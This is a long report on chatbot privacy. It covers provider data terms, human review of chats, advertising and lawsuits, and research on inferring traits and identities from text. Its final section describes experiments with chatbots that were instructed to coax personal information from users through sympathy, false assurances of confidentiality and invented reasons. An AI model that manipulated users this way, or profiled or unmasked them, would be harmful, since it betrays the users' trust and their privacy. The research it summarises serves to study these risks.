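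The relevant setting in ChatGPT is called "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object that this wording makes people feel guilty about refusing. According to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT* (November 2026), people who turn the setting off keep their chat history. Voice recordings and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have separate controls.

Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the "Keep Activity" setting both saves chats and lets the company train on them. A woman who wants to return to a two-month conversation with Gemini about her difficult pregnancy therefore has to allow training on it. Christakis thinks this puts pressure on people to accept uses they would otherwise refuse, and he recommends that providers separate saving chats from training on them. According to the notice, the activity settings also do not stop Google from turning chats into anonymised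 data to improve its services.

Anthropic's "Help Improve Claude" setting lets the company train on a user's chats. With the setting on, Anthropic may keep chats in its back-end systems for up to five years, compared with 30 days when it is off. Deleting a chat overrides the five-year period. If a user reopens and continues an old conversation, the current setting applies to it, so a chat from before the policy change can become training material.

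Grok has a privacy setting that lets users opt out of training. But in January 2026 X, the social network through which many people use Grok, changed its terms to claim a licence to use people's prompts and the replies "for any purpose", including training. Christakis thinks the licence appears to undercut the setting. It is unclear which would prevail in a dispute.

Users can also undo an opt-out by accident. In ChatGPT and Grok, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply may make the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI still had this rule in November 2026. Christakis counted at least two providers with such an override, and Google's terms have a similar effect. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats and may use them to improve its models.

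The people most likely to press these buttons may be those who have just reacted strongly to a reply. Someone who presses thumbs-down because ChatGPT responded coldly to news of a miscarriage probably means to complain about one sentence, but also releases everything they wrote before it. Providers have a good reason to collect the conversation if feedback is useless without it, but that does not explain why pressing a small icon should count as permission when the user has already refused in the settings.

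Opting out also does not stop providers from using some chats for safety purposes. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, the company may still use it to improve its safety models. OpenAI may train on chats from "Daybreak" sessions, part of a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the user has opted out. Few people who confide in ChatGPT will open a Daybreak session, but a classifier might flag a conversation about suicide or violence.

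### How long the record lasts

Providers keep chats longest when a person or a classifier has singled them out. When a Google reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, with related data such as the language, device type and location. Deleting the chat does not delete the copy because, Google says, the copy is no longer connected to the user's account. The disconnection gives the user's identity some protection, but it also means the user cannot access the copy.

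Anthropic may keep a flagged Claude conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If the man with the headaches had written something in 2026 that a classifier scored as a sign of self-harm, Anthropic could keep the text until 2028 and the score until 2033. Christakis notes that engineers can use old scores to see whether a classifier has begun to flag conversations more or less often. But a score that means "possible self-harm" is a kind of health information, and by 2033 the text that might show it was a false alarm would be gone.

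King and colleagues found that some developers keep chat data indefinitely. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, which Christakis cites, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. No provider in the table offers that for ordinary chats.

### Who reads the chats

All five companies in Christakis's study reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google prominently warned users, telling those on Gemini not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Christakis praises this candour but cites a task force of European data protection regulators, which found that companies may not shift their legal responsibility onto users by telling them to be careful what they type.

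In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents and real prompts that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Part of the aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human, changes that critics of companion chatbots have asked for. The contractors sometimes saw whole conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details could get through its filters. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing what they wrote.

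The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The summary can show what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. OpenAI first runs the text through a model named Privacy Filter, which removes personal information, but the company admits that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

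Such a filter would remove almost nothing from the message about the headaches. The reviewer would read about the man's symptoms, his fear, his wife and her mother's diagnosis, without knowing who he was. How serious a loss of privacy this is depends on what he was trying to protect. A stranger who cannot identify him is unlikely to tell his wife. But, like the more guarded participants in Lucas and colleagues' experiment, he might well have written less if he had known a person could read it.

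Nobody outside OpenAI knows how likely a reviewer is to read a given chat, but invented numbers can show how the risk adds up. If 500 reviewers each read 100 conversations a day, and users hold 500 million conversations a day, reviewers would read one conversation in 10,000. Someone who had three conversations a day for a year would then have roughly a 10% chance that a reviewer read at least one. This assumes that reviewers pick chats at random. If they concentrate on emotional conversations, where sycophancy does the most harm, people who confide in the chatbot would face a higher risk.

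Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that it does so for users who switch on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Christakis, however, found that the setting is on unless the user turns it off.

404 Media, Cox's publication, asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but after the article appeared it pointed to a help page. By December 2026, OpenAI stated on a help page that a "limited number" of authorised staff, as well as outside service providers, may access chats, and it asked users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review. Google gives a similar warning, but users have to go to the help centre to find OpenAI's.

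In Europe, the timing of the notice may matter legally. Constantin points to a September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, *EDPS v SRB*, which held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. On that reading, OpenAI cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its contractors see no usernames, though it could still argue that the help page and privacy policy were notice enough.

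### Vendors and connected services

Besides contractors, the outsiders who handle chats typically include companies that supply cloud computing, analytics, safety tools and customer support. All five providers promise in some form not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers the promises genuine. The promises mean that no other company receives the chats for its own commercial use, but a provider can still share them with companies that work for it.

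Much of the sharing of chat data with outside firms is ordinary, and some of it protects users, as when a firm audits a safety system. Contracts normally restrict what these firms can do with the data. Christakis complains that users cannot find out which firms see the full text and which get only statistics or redacted extracts. OpenAI says it shares the minimum necessary with "trusted service providers", which is reassuring but does not identify them.

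Gemini and Grok share data more widely because each is part of a larger group of services. Gemini can draw on a person's Google Search or YouTube history, and when it works with another company's app, that company handles the data under its own policy. Users can also make small apps inside Gemini and share them, and Google warns that an app's maker can see whatever others enter in it. Someone who filled in a friend's mood tracker would reveal their moods to the friend, losing social as well as institutional privacy.

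### Temporary chats and memory

Temporary chats are the closest most providers come to offering an unrecorded conversation, but the company still keeps them for between three days and about a month. Google says it keeps them for 72 hours partly to recover from system failures, and that Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its replies.

The terms of a "temporary" chat can change. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI stated that temporary chats neither use nor create memories. By November, its help pages said that users starting a temporary chat could choose between a personalised version, which can use existing memories, and one with personalisation off. Neither version adds to memory. But someone who chose a temporary chat to get a fresh opinion on their marriage could, in the personalised version, get an answer based partly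 on what ChatGPT had already stored about it. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one and the account's training setting applies.

Memory affects nearly every other practice. Reviewers can see stored facts, as they did in Project Lily, and providers can use those facts to help choose advertisements. Turning memory off stops personalisation, but OpenAI's safety features may still use limited context from the past in rare, high-risk situations. For example, a person who mentioned a suicide plan on Monday may need a different answer on Tuesday.

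### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. People on the Plus and Pro plans do not see ads, nor do users whom OpenAI identifies as under 18. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company matches advertisers' ads with the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, with past chats and memories. Labeled ads appear below the reply, and OpenAI says they do not influence it.

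Christakis found that personalisation was on by default. Users can turn it off, but OpenAI still uses the current conversation to choose the ad. Free plan users who want no ads can pay for a higher plan or accept fewer free messages a day. This trade-off for privacy falls mostly on people with little money. Judging by the interviews about the cost of therapy, they are also among those with the most reason to confide in a chatbot.

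When OpenAI announced its test of ads in January 2026, it said they would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. So someone who asks about headaches should not see an ad for painkillers under the answer. But much intimate talk falls outside any such list. A person might discuss a lonely weekend or a row about money without using a word that software would recognise as sensitive.

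OpenAI promises that it never shares chats and memories with advertisers. It repeats the promise beside the settings switch for using past conversations, according to the screen text quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*. But if OpenAI matches a debt adviser's ad to conversations about debt, the adviser can guess what people who click it have been chatting about. Under its *EU privacy policy*, OpenAI could also receive details of what people buy from its advertisers and use them to make ads more relevant.

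ChatGPT's ad arrangements vary by place and have kept changing. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a version in which ads at first reflect only the current question, the device and a rough location, and OpenAI asks users to opt in before using anything more. That is a better default than the one Christakis recorded in February.

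Meta went further, and earlier, because it already had an advertising business to connect to its assistant. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. For example, Meta said that someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for ads, and it did not introduce the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. In Nissenbaum's terms, Meta moves information from a conversation into a different setting, whereas an ad under a ChatGPT reply stays where the user was talking.

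Other companies have kept ads out of their chatbots and made a selling point of it. Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign about this, Christakis reports, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in Gemini. In May 2026 Google said it did not use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users if this changed. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it may have an incentive to change this policy.

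### Health modes

Some companies now offer a separate space for chats about health. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, an area of the app where users can connect their medical records and fitness app data. It promised to keep chats and memories there separate from the rest of ChatGPT and not to train its main models on them. These terms are stronger than those for ordinary chats, and they apply by default.

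The privacy terms depend on where a conversation takes place. ChatGPT's usual terms apply in the ordinary chat box unless the user accepts a suggestion to move the conversation to ChatGPT Health. That product is easy to confuse with ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to organisations under a business contract. Christakis proposes a stricter design called Sealed Mode, which would limit staff access to the chat as well as its uses.

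### What the companies argue in court

Two proposed class actions from 2026 challenge OpenAI's handling of chats. In one, a ChatGPT user alleges that the company wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. ClawBeat's *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Chats, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) summarises a complaint of this kind by a user, Saje Lim. It alleges that tracking tools on the ChatGPT website passed on users' queries, including her questions about health and diet, while those users were logged in to Meta's and Google's services. The complaint relies on federal and Californian laws against intercepting communications.

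In August 2026 OpenAI asked Marilyn Huff, a federal judge in San Diego, to throw out the user's suit over disclosures to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued "she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", and that these documents tell users the company may disclose their prompts to third parties. This argument leaves open whether the disclosures happened as she describes.

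OpenAI's argument is hard to reconcile with how people behave, since most of the users whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed had never read a privacy policy. Courts in the United States often hold people to terms they accepted without reading, but that doesn't settle whether a general statement about third parties covers the specific practice. OpenAI also tells users on its help page that it does not share their chats for marketing or advertising. A careful reader could find this consistent with a policy that permits disclosure to third parties, since service providers are third parties. But a user who had read only the help page would be surprised to learn that she had consented to anything involving Meta.

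The second suit followed the Project Lily report. Two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The leak supports the allegation that contractors read chats. Whether users consented and whether OpenAI misled anyone will depend on the same documents that Christakis studied.

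Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling yet. The nearest precedent is a proposed class action that accused Google of using Gemini to track people's emails, chats and video calls. A federal judge in California dismissed it in July 2026, Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports, because the plaintiffs had not given enough detail about what data Google accessed or what harm they might face. The judge allowed them to try again. Such detail is difficult for any user to provide because the company holds it. The users suing over Project Lily have an advantage, since someone leaked the documents.

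### Four beliefs and the written terms

Some users in the interview studies trusted the companies more than the companies' documents justify, and others assumed the worst about practices that the documents limit.

None of the five chatbots' terms support the belief that no person will read a chat. If a ChatGPT user turns off training, OpenAI's terms no longer give model improvement as a reason for people to access their chats, but still allow access for abuse investigations, support requests and legal matters.

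OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it had already stripped the identifying details and separated the chat from the account. One of Chiu and Foote's participants was sure that the provider kept a copy of anything a user deleted. Under this policy, that is true only of the exceptions.

Another user, in Kwesi and colleagues' study, imagined that the system constantly learned from one big database. Christakis explains that providers instead train models in periodic runs, so something typed today cannot appear in another user's reply tonight through training. This also makes training hard to reverse. Opting out applies to new chats, and a company cannot reliably remove what a finished model has already learned. Chatbots may not explain this clearly. When Christakis asked all five whether unpublished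 ideas could leak to other users, each first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as using placeholders or moving sensitive work offline. He treats the replies as evidence of what users are told, since a model can be wrong about its own provider.

The participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study assumed that companies would use her data regardless. She was partly right, because safety review continues whatever the settings. But the settings can, at least on paper, end training on new ChatGPT conversations and stop past chats from shaping the ads. She could not check how her data was used. Providers rarely specify when a chat goes to a human reviewer, and users typically have no way to find out whether theirs did.

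## Technical tests: what a conversation reveals beyond its words

Company policies mostly cover the words people type and the data logged with them. But a provider, or anyone else who obtains a chat, can also infer things the user never typed. Researchers test this by giving a language model someone's text, asking it for facts about the writer, and checking the answers.

Suppose someone sends a chatbot this message: "Can't sleep again. I'm on at six and the kids are only here till Sunday. The new tablets make me feel flat, and I can't face telling my sister I've missed the rent." The writer says that they can't sleep, are taking new tablets and have missed the rent, but a reader can guess more than that.

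| Words | Likely inference | What else they could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "on at six" | Shift work, perhaps in a hospital or warehouse | A single early start |
| "the kids are only here till Sunday" | A separated parent who shares custody | A grandparent or aunt minding children |
| "tablets make me feel flat" | Treatment for depression | A drug for epilepsy or blood pressure |
| "tablets", not "pills" or "meds" | Probably not American | An American who grew up elsewhere |

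### Guessing facts about real people

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind most of this evidence. It opens with a comment about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre.

The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. Then they had nine models guess the same attributes from the comments. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time. It was right about sex 98% of the time, location 86% and income 63%. Using it cost roughly a hundredth as much as using human labellers.

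Even after a commercial tool had deleted places, ages, dates and similar details, GPT-4 got the location right 55% of the time.

The 85.5% figure covers only attributes that a human reader of the same profile had felt fairly sure about. It therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader about things a reader could find, not how much GPT-4 could learn about a Reddit user picked at random.

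Zaman and Garimella had better data for checking guesses about the people who donated their ChatGPT histories, because the 1,057 donors had reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers deleted every message their filter flagged as describing the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then used an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer donors' traits from the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lower when labels are wrong or missed.

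| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model got country or gender right, it had typically settled on the answer within the first 5% of the person's messages. Some of these guesses were easy, since most Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese. The model labelled 165 of 360 women as men, often citing their technical questions as the reason, and it did not put any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group.

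Zaman and Garimella compared the chats of 212 Indian data donors with their Google and YouTube histories. Chats were better for guessing age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for guessing gender, religion and income. This suggests that chats add to what a search history reveals, but not that they are far more revealing about every trait.

Personality may be harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. The models had limited success in predicting the speakers' scores on a short personality questionnaire, though newer models might do better.

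### What one mental health conversation gives away

A provider often holds months of someone's chats, but a single intimate conversation may be revealing enough. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to measure how much such conversations reveal, partly because testing real people would have meant collecting their diagnoses along with their chats.

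The study used 240 profiles from the US government's National Health Interview Survey, with 80 people at each of three levels of psychological distress. Each profile had 21 attributes, including age, occupation, marital status, depression, counselling and medication. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person in a text chat. It was instructed to treat personal details as private and to stay vague or deflect when something felt too sensitive. A psychotherapist on the research team reviewed these instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played a supportive general chatbot that could not see the profile.

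The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 each finished transcript, again without the profile, and asked for up to three ranked guesses about every attribute. It found enough evidence to make guesses for about nine attributes per conversation, or 2,166 of the 5,040 profile entries.

| Measure | First guess right | Any of the three guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 2,166 attempted entries | 76.5% | 94.3% |
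| Share of all 5,040 entries | 33% | 41% |
| Attributes per conversation, out of 21 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

The accuracy figures of 76.5% and 94.3% therefore apply only where the model made a guess. One chat reveals 33% to 41% of a person's whole profile, or about seven to nine of the 21 attributes.

Six of the attributes, including mental health conditions and recent counselling, were especially sensitive. The model recovered at least one of the six in 239 of the 240 conversations and all six in 45%. Both figures are generous because they count an attribute as recovered if any of the model's three guesses was right. One of the six, the person's level of distress, has only three possible values, so three different guesses are bound to include the right one.

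Even when only its first guess counted, the model identified the person's mental health conditions in about 222 of the 240 conversations. But anxiety and depression are good default guesses for anyone who seeks this kind of support, and Wang and colleagues do not compare the model with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The first guess about sexual orientation was right 93% of the time, but the same doubt applies because most people are straight.

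The study also does not separate facts users stated from facts the model inferred. If a simulated user mentioned "my husband", the model's correct guess about marital status counts the same as one inferred from hints. The results show how much a reader could learn from the conversation, but some unknown part of that is what users stated directly.

Using simulated users probably distorted the results in both directions. The researchers compared their conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions, and the model found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation in both sets, but the attributes differed. Simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% of the real sessions, but revealed their sex in only 25%, compared with 86%. Real chats may therefore expose less about mental health than the study suggests, and more about who the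 person is. A model playing a 52-year-old farmer also writes what its training data suggests such a man would write, and the comparison cannot rule out that this is easier for another model to interpret than a real farmer's messages.

In the simulation, people in serious distress gave away no more than people in mild distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

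### Naming the writer

Many users leave out their names to protect themselves. The strongest evidence that this can fail is *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models one text at a time, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

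Claude Fable 5.2 also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. On recent public texts, when it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. Someone using the model to identify authors could therefore ignore its low-confidence answers and mostly trust the rest.

The method depends on the model having seen a lot of the person's writing in training. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown to it. The man with the headaches is probably safe from this if he has never published much online. An academic or a frequent Reddit poster who leaves her name out of a chat has less protection than she may think. Desai and colleagues did not test chatbot conversations, and people may write differently when confiding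 in a chatbot.

People can also be identified by what they describe. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on partly redacted transcripts, released by Anthropic, of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about their work. The researchers gave a model with web search the 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed their past research. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, but that number is uncertain because they had no official list to check against. Scientists are also unusually easy to trace because their projects appear in published papers, whereas a quarrel with a spouse normally leaves nothing online to match.

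Even without a public match, ordinary facts quickly reduce the number of people a conversation could be about. In Wang and colleagues' most revealing conversation, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes, with an attribute counted if any of three guesses was correct. The attributes described a married 43-year-old woman who was a health practitioner in a hospital, had a child at home, and suffered from anxiety and depression. Suppose the log also places her in a town of 100,000 people. If half are women, one in 75 is aged 43 and one in 40 is a health practitioner, about 17 people fit before considering her marriage or child. These proportions are invented, and the true number would be higher because many health workers are women, but a colleague would need far fewer details to recognize her.

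Identifying who wrote a chat matters most after the chat has left the provider without its account details, whether in a leak, a research dataset or a contractor's queue.

### How memory builds a profile

A chatbot's memory feature can preserve a guess about a user after the conversation ends. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users, drawn from the donated histories of 80 people. Only 4% were saved after an explicit request to remember something, close to the share in Zaman and Hoque's larger sample. About 52% contained psychological information, such as emotions, desires or beliefs. One note recorded a named user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

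OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, but 35% of the participants had health information in their notes. The percentages are approximate because a model did the labelling, and it agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time on a sample of personal data.

Most of the notes (84%) were based directly on what the user had written, so memory mainly collects disclosures. But collecting them changes what they reveal. Zaman and Hoque found that notes could present passing complaints as lasting traits. One listed a "persistent dry cough" and an evening fever as traits of the user. Another, with details the researchers altered, combined a 52-year-old's farm work and treatment for severe depression in a single entry. Anyone reading that note would see both facts together without having to search the chats.

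A chatbot's record of a user's mood can also go out of date. One woman interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) was happily singing karaoke when her AI companion asked if she was okay. It asked because she had been low two days earlier.

These studies of ChatGPT's notes cover its older memory design. OpenAI's newer design, which it calls "dreaming", combines information from many conversations in the background. It could, in principle, link medication mentioned in March to a custody arrangement mentioned in June, and store a conclusion that no single chat contained.

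Such a profile would be useful but would often contain mistakes. If each guess were right 76.5% of the time and the errors were independent, a profile of nine guesses would contain about two mistakes on average, and only about one profile in eleven would have none. An advertiser can tolerate that because a badly chosen ad costs little. But if an insurer or employer relied on the profile, both its accurate entries and its mistakes could harm the person it describes.

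### Who could use a profile

Advertising is the best documented commercial use of chats, and both OpenAI and Meta use them to choose ads. Providers also infer users' traits for purposes other than advertising. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used signals such as the times of day people are active to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18, so that it can apply stricter protections to them.

There appears to be no documented case of an insurer using a profile drawn from someone's consumer chats. American health insurers generally may not charge people more for having been ill, but life and disability insurers would have a motive to use such a profile because they can usually take a history of depression into account. They would still need to obtain it, though, and the chatbot providers promise not to sell user data.

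Employers have a similar motive, and there is equally little documented evidence that they act on it. An employer may be able to read chats on a workplace account that it manages, which is a reason not to confide there, but managing that account does not give it access to a personal one. Zaman and Garimella warn that, less directly, advertising systems could use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of jobs, credit or housing. They did not measure whether this happens with chats.

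If a chatbot company is sold, its records of users' conversations could pass to the buyer. Privacy policies commonly allow this. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court approved the sale of its customers' genetic data to a non-profit led by its co-founder. No major chatbot provider has gone through anything similar, and a buyer might have to keep the original privacy promises. But someone who confided in a small companion app has more reason to worry about the company's finances than a ChatGPT user does.

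The fact that a model can infer something does not mean anyone has asked it to. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each person they tried to identify. The remaining questions are whether someone has access to the chats, whether they have a reason to look, and whether a rule or promise stops them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that chatbots could end a conversation with a summary of what it might reveal about the user. That would help people see the risk before they confide again. But the provider would have to draw those inferences itself, so the summary would protect privacy only if the provider deleted them afterwards.

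## Experiments on drawing out secrets and influencing users

The technical tests treated people's words as fixed. A live chatbot can affect what people write by asking questions, and what they do afterwards by giving advice. One risk is that it gets people to reveal more than they meant to. Another is that it uses what it knows about them to change what they think, buy or do.

### Chatbots that ask for personal details

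Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. Participants could talk about anything they liked, and they knew only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot. The researchers combined three freely downloadable models with four sets of instructions:

- Benign chatbots simply held a conversation.
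- Direct chatbots openly asked for personal information throughout.
- Help-first chatbots answered the user's request and then asked.
- Sympathetic chatbots did the same, but also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

A program then counted the personal details in each transcript. People told the benign chatbots almost nothing about themselves. The direct and help-first chatbots collected the most, with no clear difference between them, and the sympathetic ones came in between.

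All three kinds of data-collecting chatbot got more people to disclose information than a form did. When the researchers asked people to fill in a form before chatting, in return for a more personalised conversation, 24% gave at least some details and 6% answered every question. More than 90% of the people who talked to the data-collecting chatbots disclosed something, and more than 80% responded to every request.

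Participants rated the direct and help-first chatbots as riskier and thought they asked for too much. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Some people protected themselves by giving false details. The researchers confirmed 40 cases by checking a sample of chats against the recruitment site's records. Of these, 33 involved the direct and help-first chatbots, four the sympathetic ones and three the benign ones.

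People trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the benign ones, and none reported discomfort. Zhan and colleagues therefore consider this the most effective approach, although it collected fewer details than the other two. That judgment is fair if the person behind the chatbot wants true answers from unsuspecting people. The assurance of confidentiality is the most troubling part, because in a real attack it would not bind whoever read the chats.

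Most of the details participants disclosed were not intimate. They mentioned age, hobbies and country most often, and health and income less often. The experiment shows a large increase in how much people disclosed, but is weaker evidence of how intimate their disclosures were. Its participants had no particular reason to confide in anyone, and a person with a real worry might tell a benign chatbot far more. Zhan and colleagues still decided not to publish the transcripts, because the dates of someone's career moves could identify them even after software had removed the names.

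### Going after a particular fact

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could extract a chosen kind of information without arousing suspicion. The researchers recruited 84 people in China, mostly young and with technical backgrounds, who each had nine conversations about study, work or everyday life. Some chatbots tried to get a specific category of information, such as financial or medical, and the others tried to get anything personal.

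In the most elaborate version, a model estimated from the conversation how willing and how able the person was to share. The system then chose one of four approaches, ranging from moving gradually out of small talk to giving a false reason for needing the information. Finally, it reworded any reply that seemed too intrusive.

This adaptive version obtained the information it was after in 73.3% of conversations. The paper gives two different success rates, 20.2% and 32.7%, for a comparison chatbot with the same hidden aim and the same rewording but none of the four approaches. The adaptive version's rate was therefore either more than triple or more than double the comparison chatbot's, depending on which figure is correct.

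Seeking a specific type of information made the most difference when that information was sensitive. Across the approaches, people disclosed medical or health information in 55% of conversations when the chatbot sought it, and in 20% when the chatbot sought any personal information. For information such as ID numbers and account details, the figures were about 44% and zero. One participant gave a phone number in return for study reminders that the chatbot had made up. Another refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it, and a friendlier chatbot would not have changed that.

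The researchers conclude that people did not detect the manipulation, but they base this on ratings and comments. Participants rated the adaptive chatbot as highly as the comparison chatbot on trust and satisfaction, and sometimes higher. Since the comparison chatbot was also trying to draw out information, the ratings do not show how either would compare with an honest one. One participant said it was "hard to refuse the chatbot" because it seemed so enthusiastic, which suggests the participant felt some pressure without knowing its purpose.

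The study split its participants among 14 versions of the chatbot, about six people each, so the exact percentages are imprecise. The researchers also did not check whether the disclosures were true. Participants said afterwards that they had been truthful, but the false details in Zhan and colleagues' experiment give some reason to doubt this.

Neither experiment shows that a major provider instructs its chatbot to do this. The more immediate risk comes from outsiders, because several platforms let anyone publish a custom chatbot with their own instructions. Zhan and colleagues count more than three million of these chatbots in OpenAI's store alone.

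People can also reveal more than they intended when nobody has instructed the chatbot to pry. Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed first used chatbots for tasks such as work emails or school assignments, then gradually began talking about their feelings. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening" until a conversation became upsetting. The interviews do not measure how many users never make this shift. This kind of gradual disclosure is hard to prevent with a warning about malicious chatbots.

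### Does personal information make a chatbot more persuasive?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates on subjects such as school uniforms, each against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents of each kind received information on the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

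Among people who debated GPT-4 with those personal facts, the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher than among people who debated another human. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal information, because the opponents differed both in what they knew and in whether they were human. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher than with a human opponent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

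Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect, and the original paper reported a statistically significant difference. In an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers reported a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the plausible range ran from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so it is unclear whether personal information helped at all.

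A much larger experiment found that personalising arguments made them slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They tried several ways of personalising the arguments, using people's initial opinions, their reasons for holding them and facts such as age and party. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

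By contrast, instructing the models to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6, a 27% gain over a simple instruction to persuade, compared with about 5% for personalisation. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a chatbot can be a risky adviser even if it knows nothing about its user.

In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's characteristics. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed that this result did not prove personalisation could never work, and said later models might do better.

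None of these studies used personal information that people would hesitate to tell a stranger. Knowing someone's party preference helps predict their views on tax, but knowing about a bereavement or an affair might give a chatbot a different kind of influence.

### Five days of advice about relationships

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days about their relationships, including setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One group's chatbot remembered summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third's started afresh each day.

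The group with memory did not become more receptive to the chatbot's advice than the group without, as would be expected if a chatbot gained influence from what people had confided. After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The gap later narrowed for the questionnaire group, but not clearly for the memory group. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so the difference probably came from its instructions to personalise.

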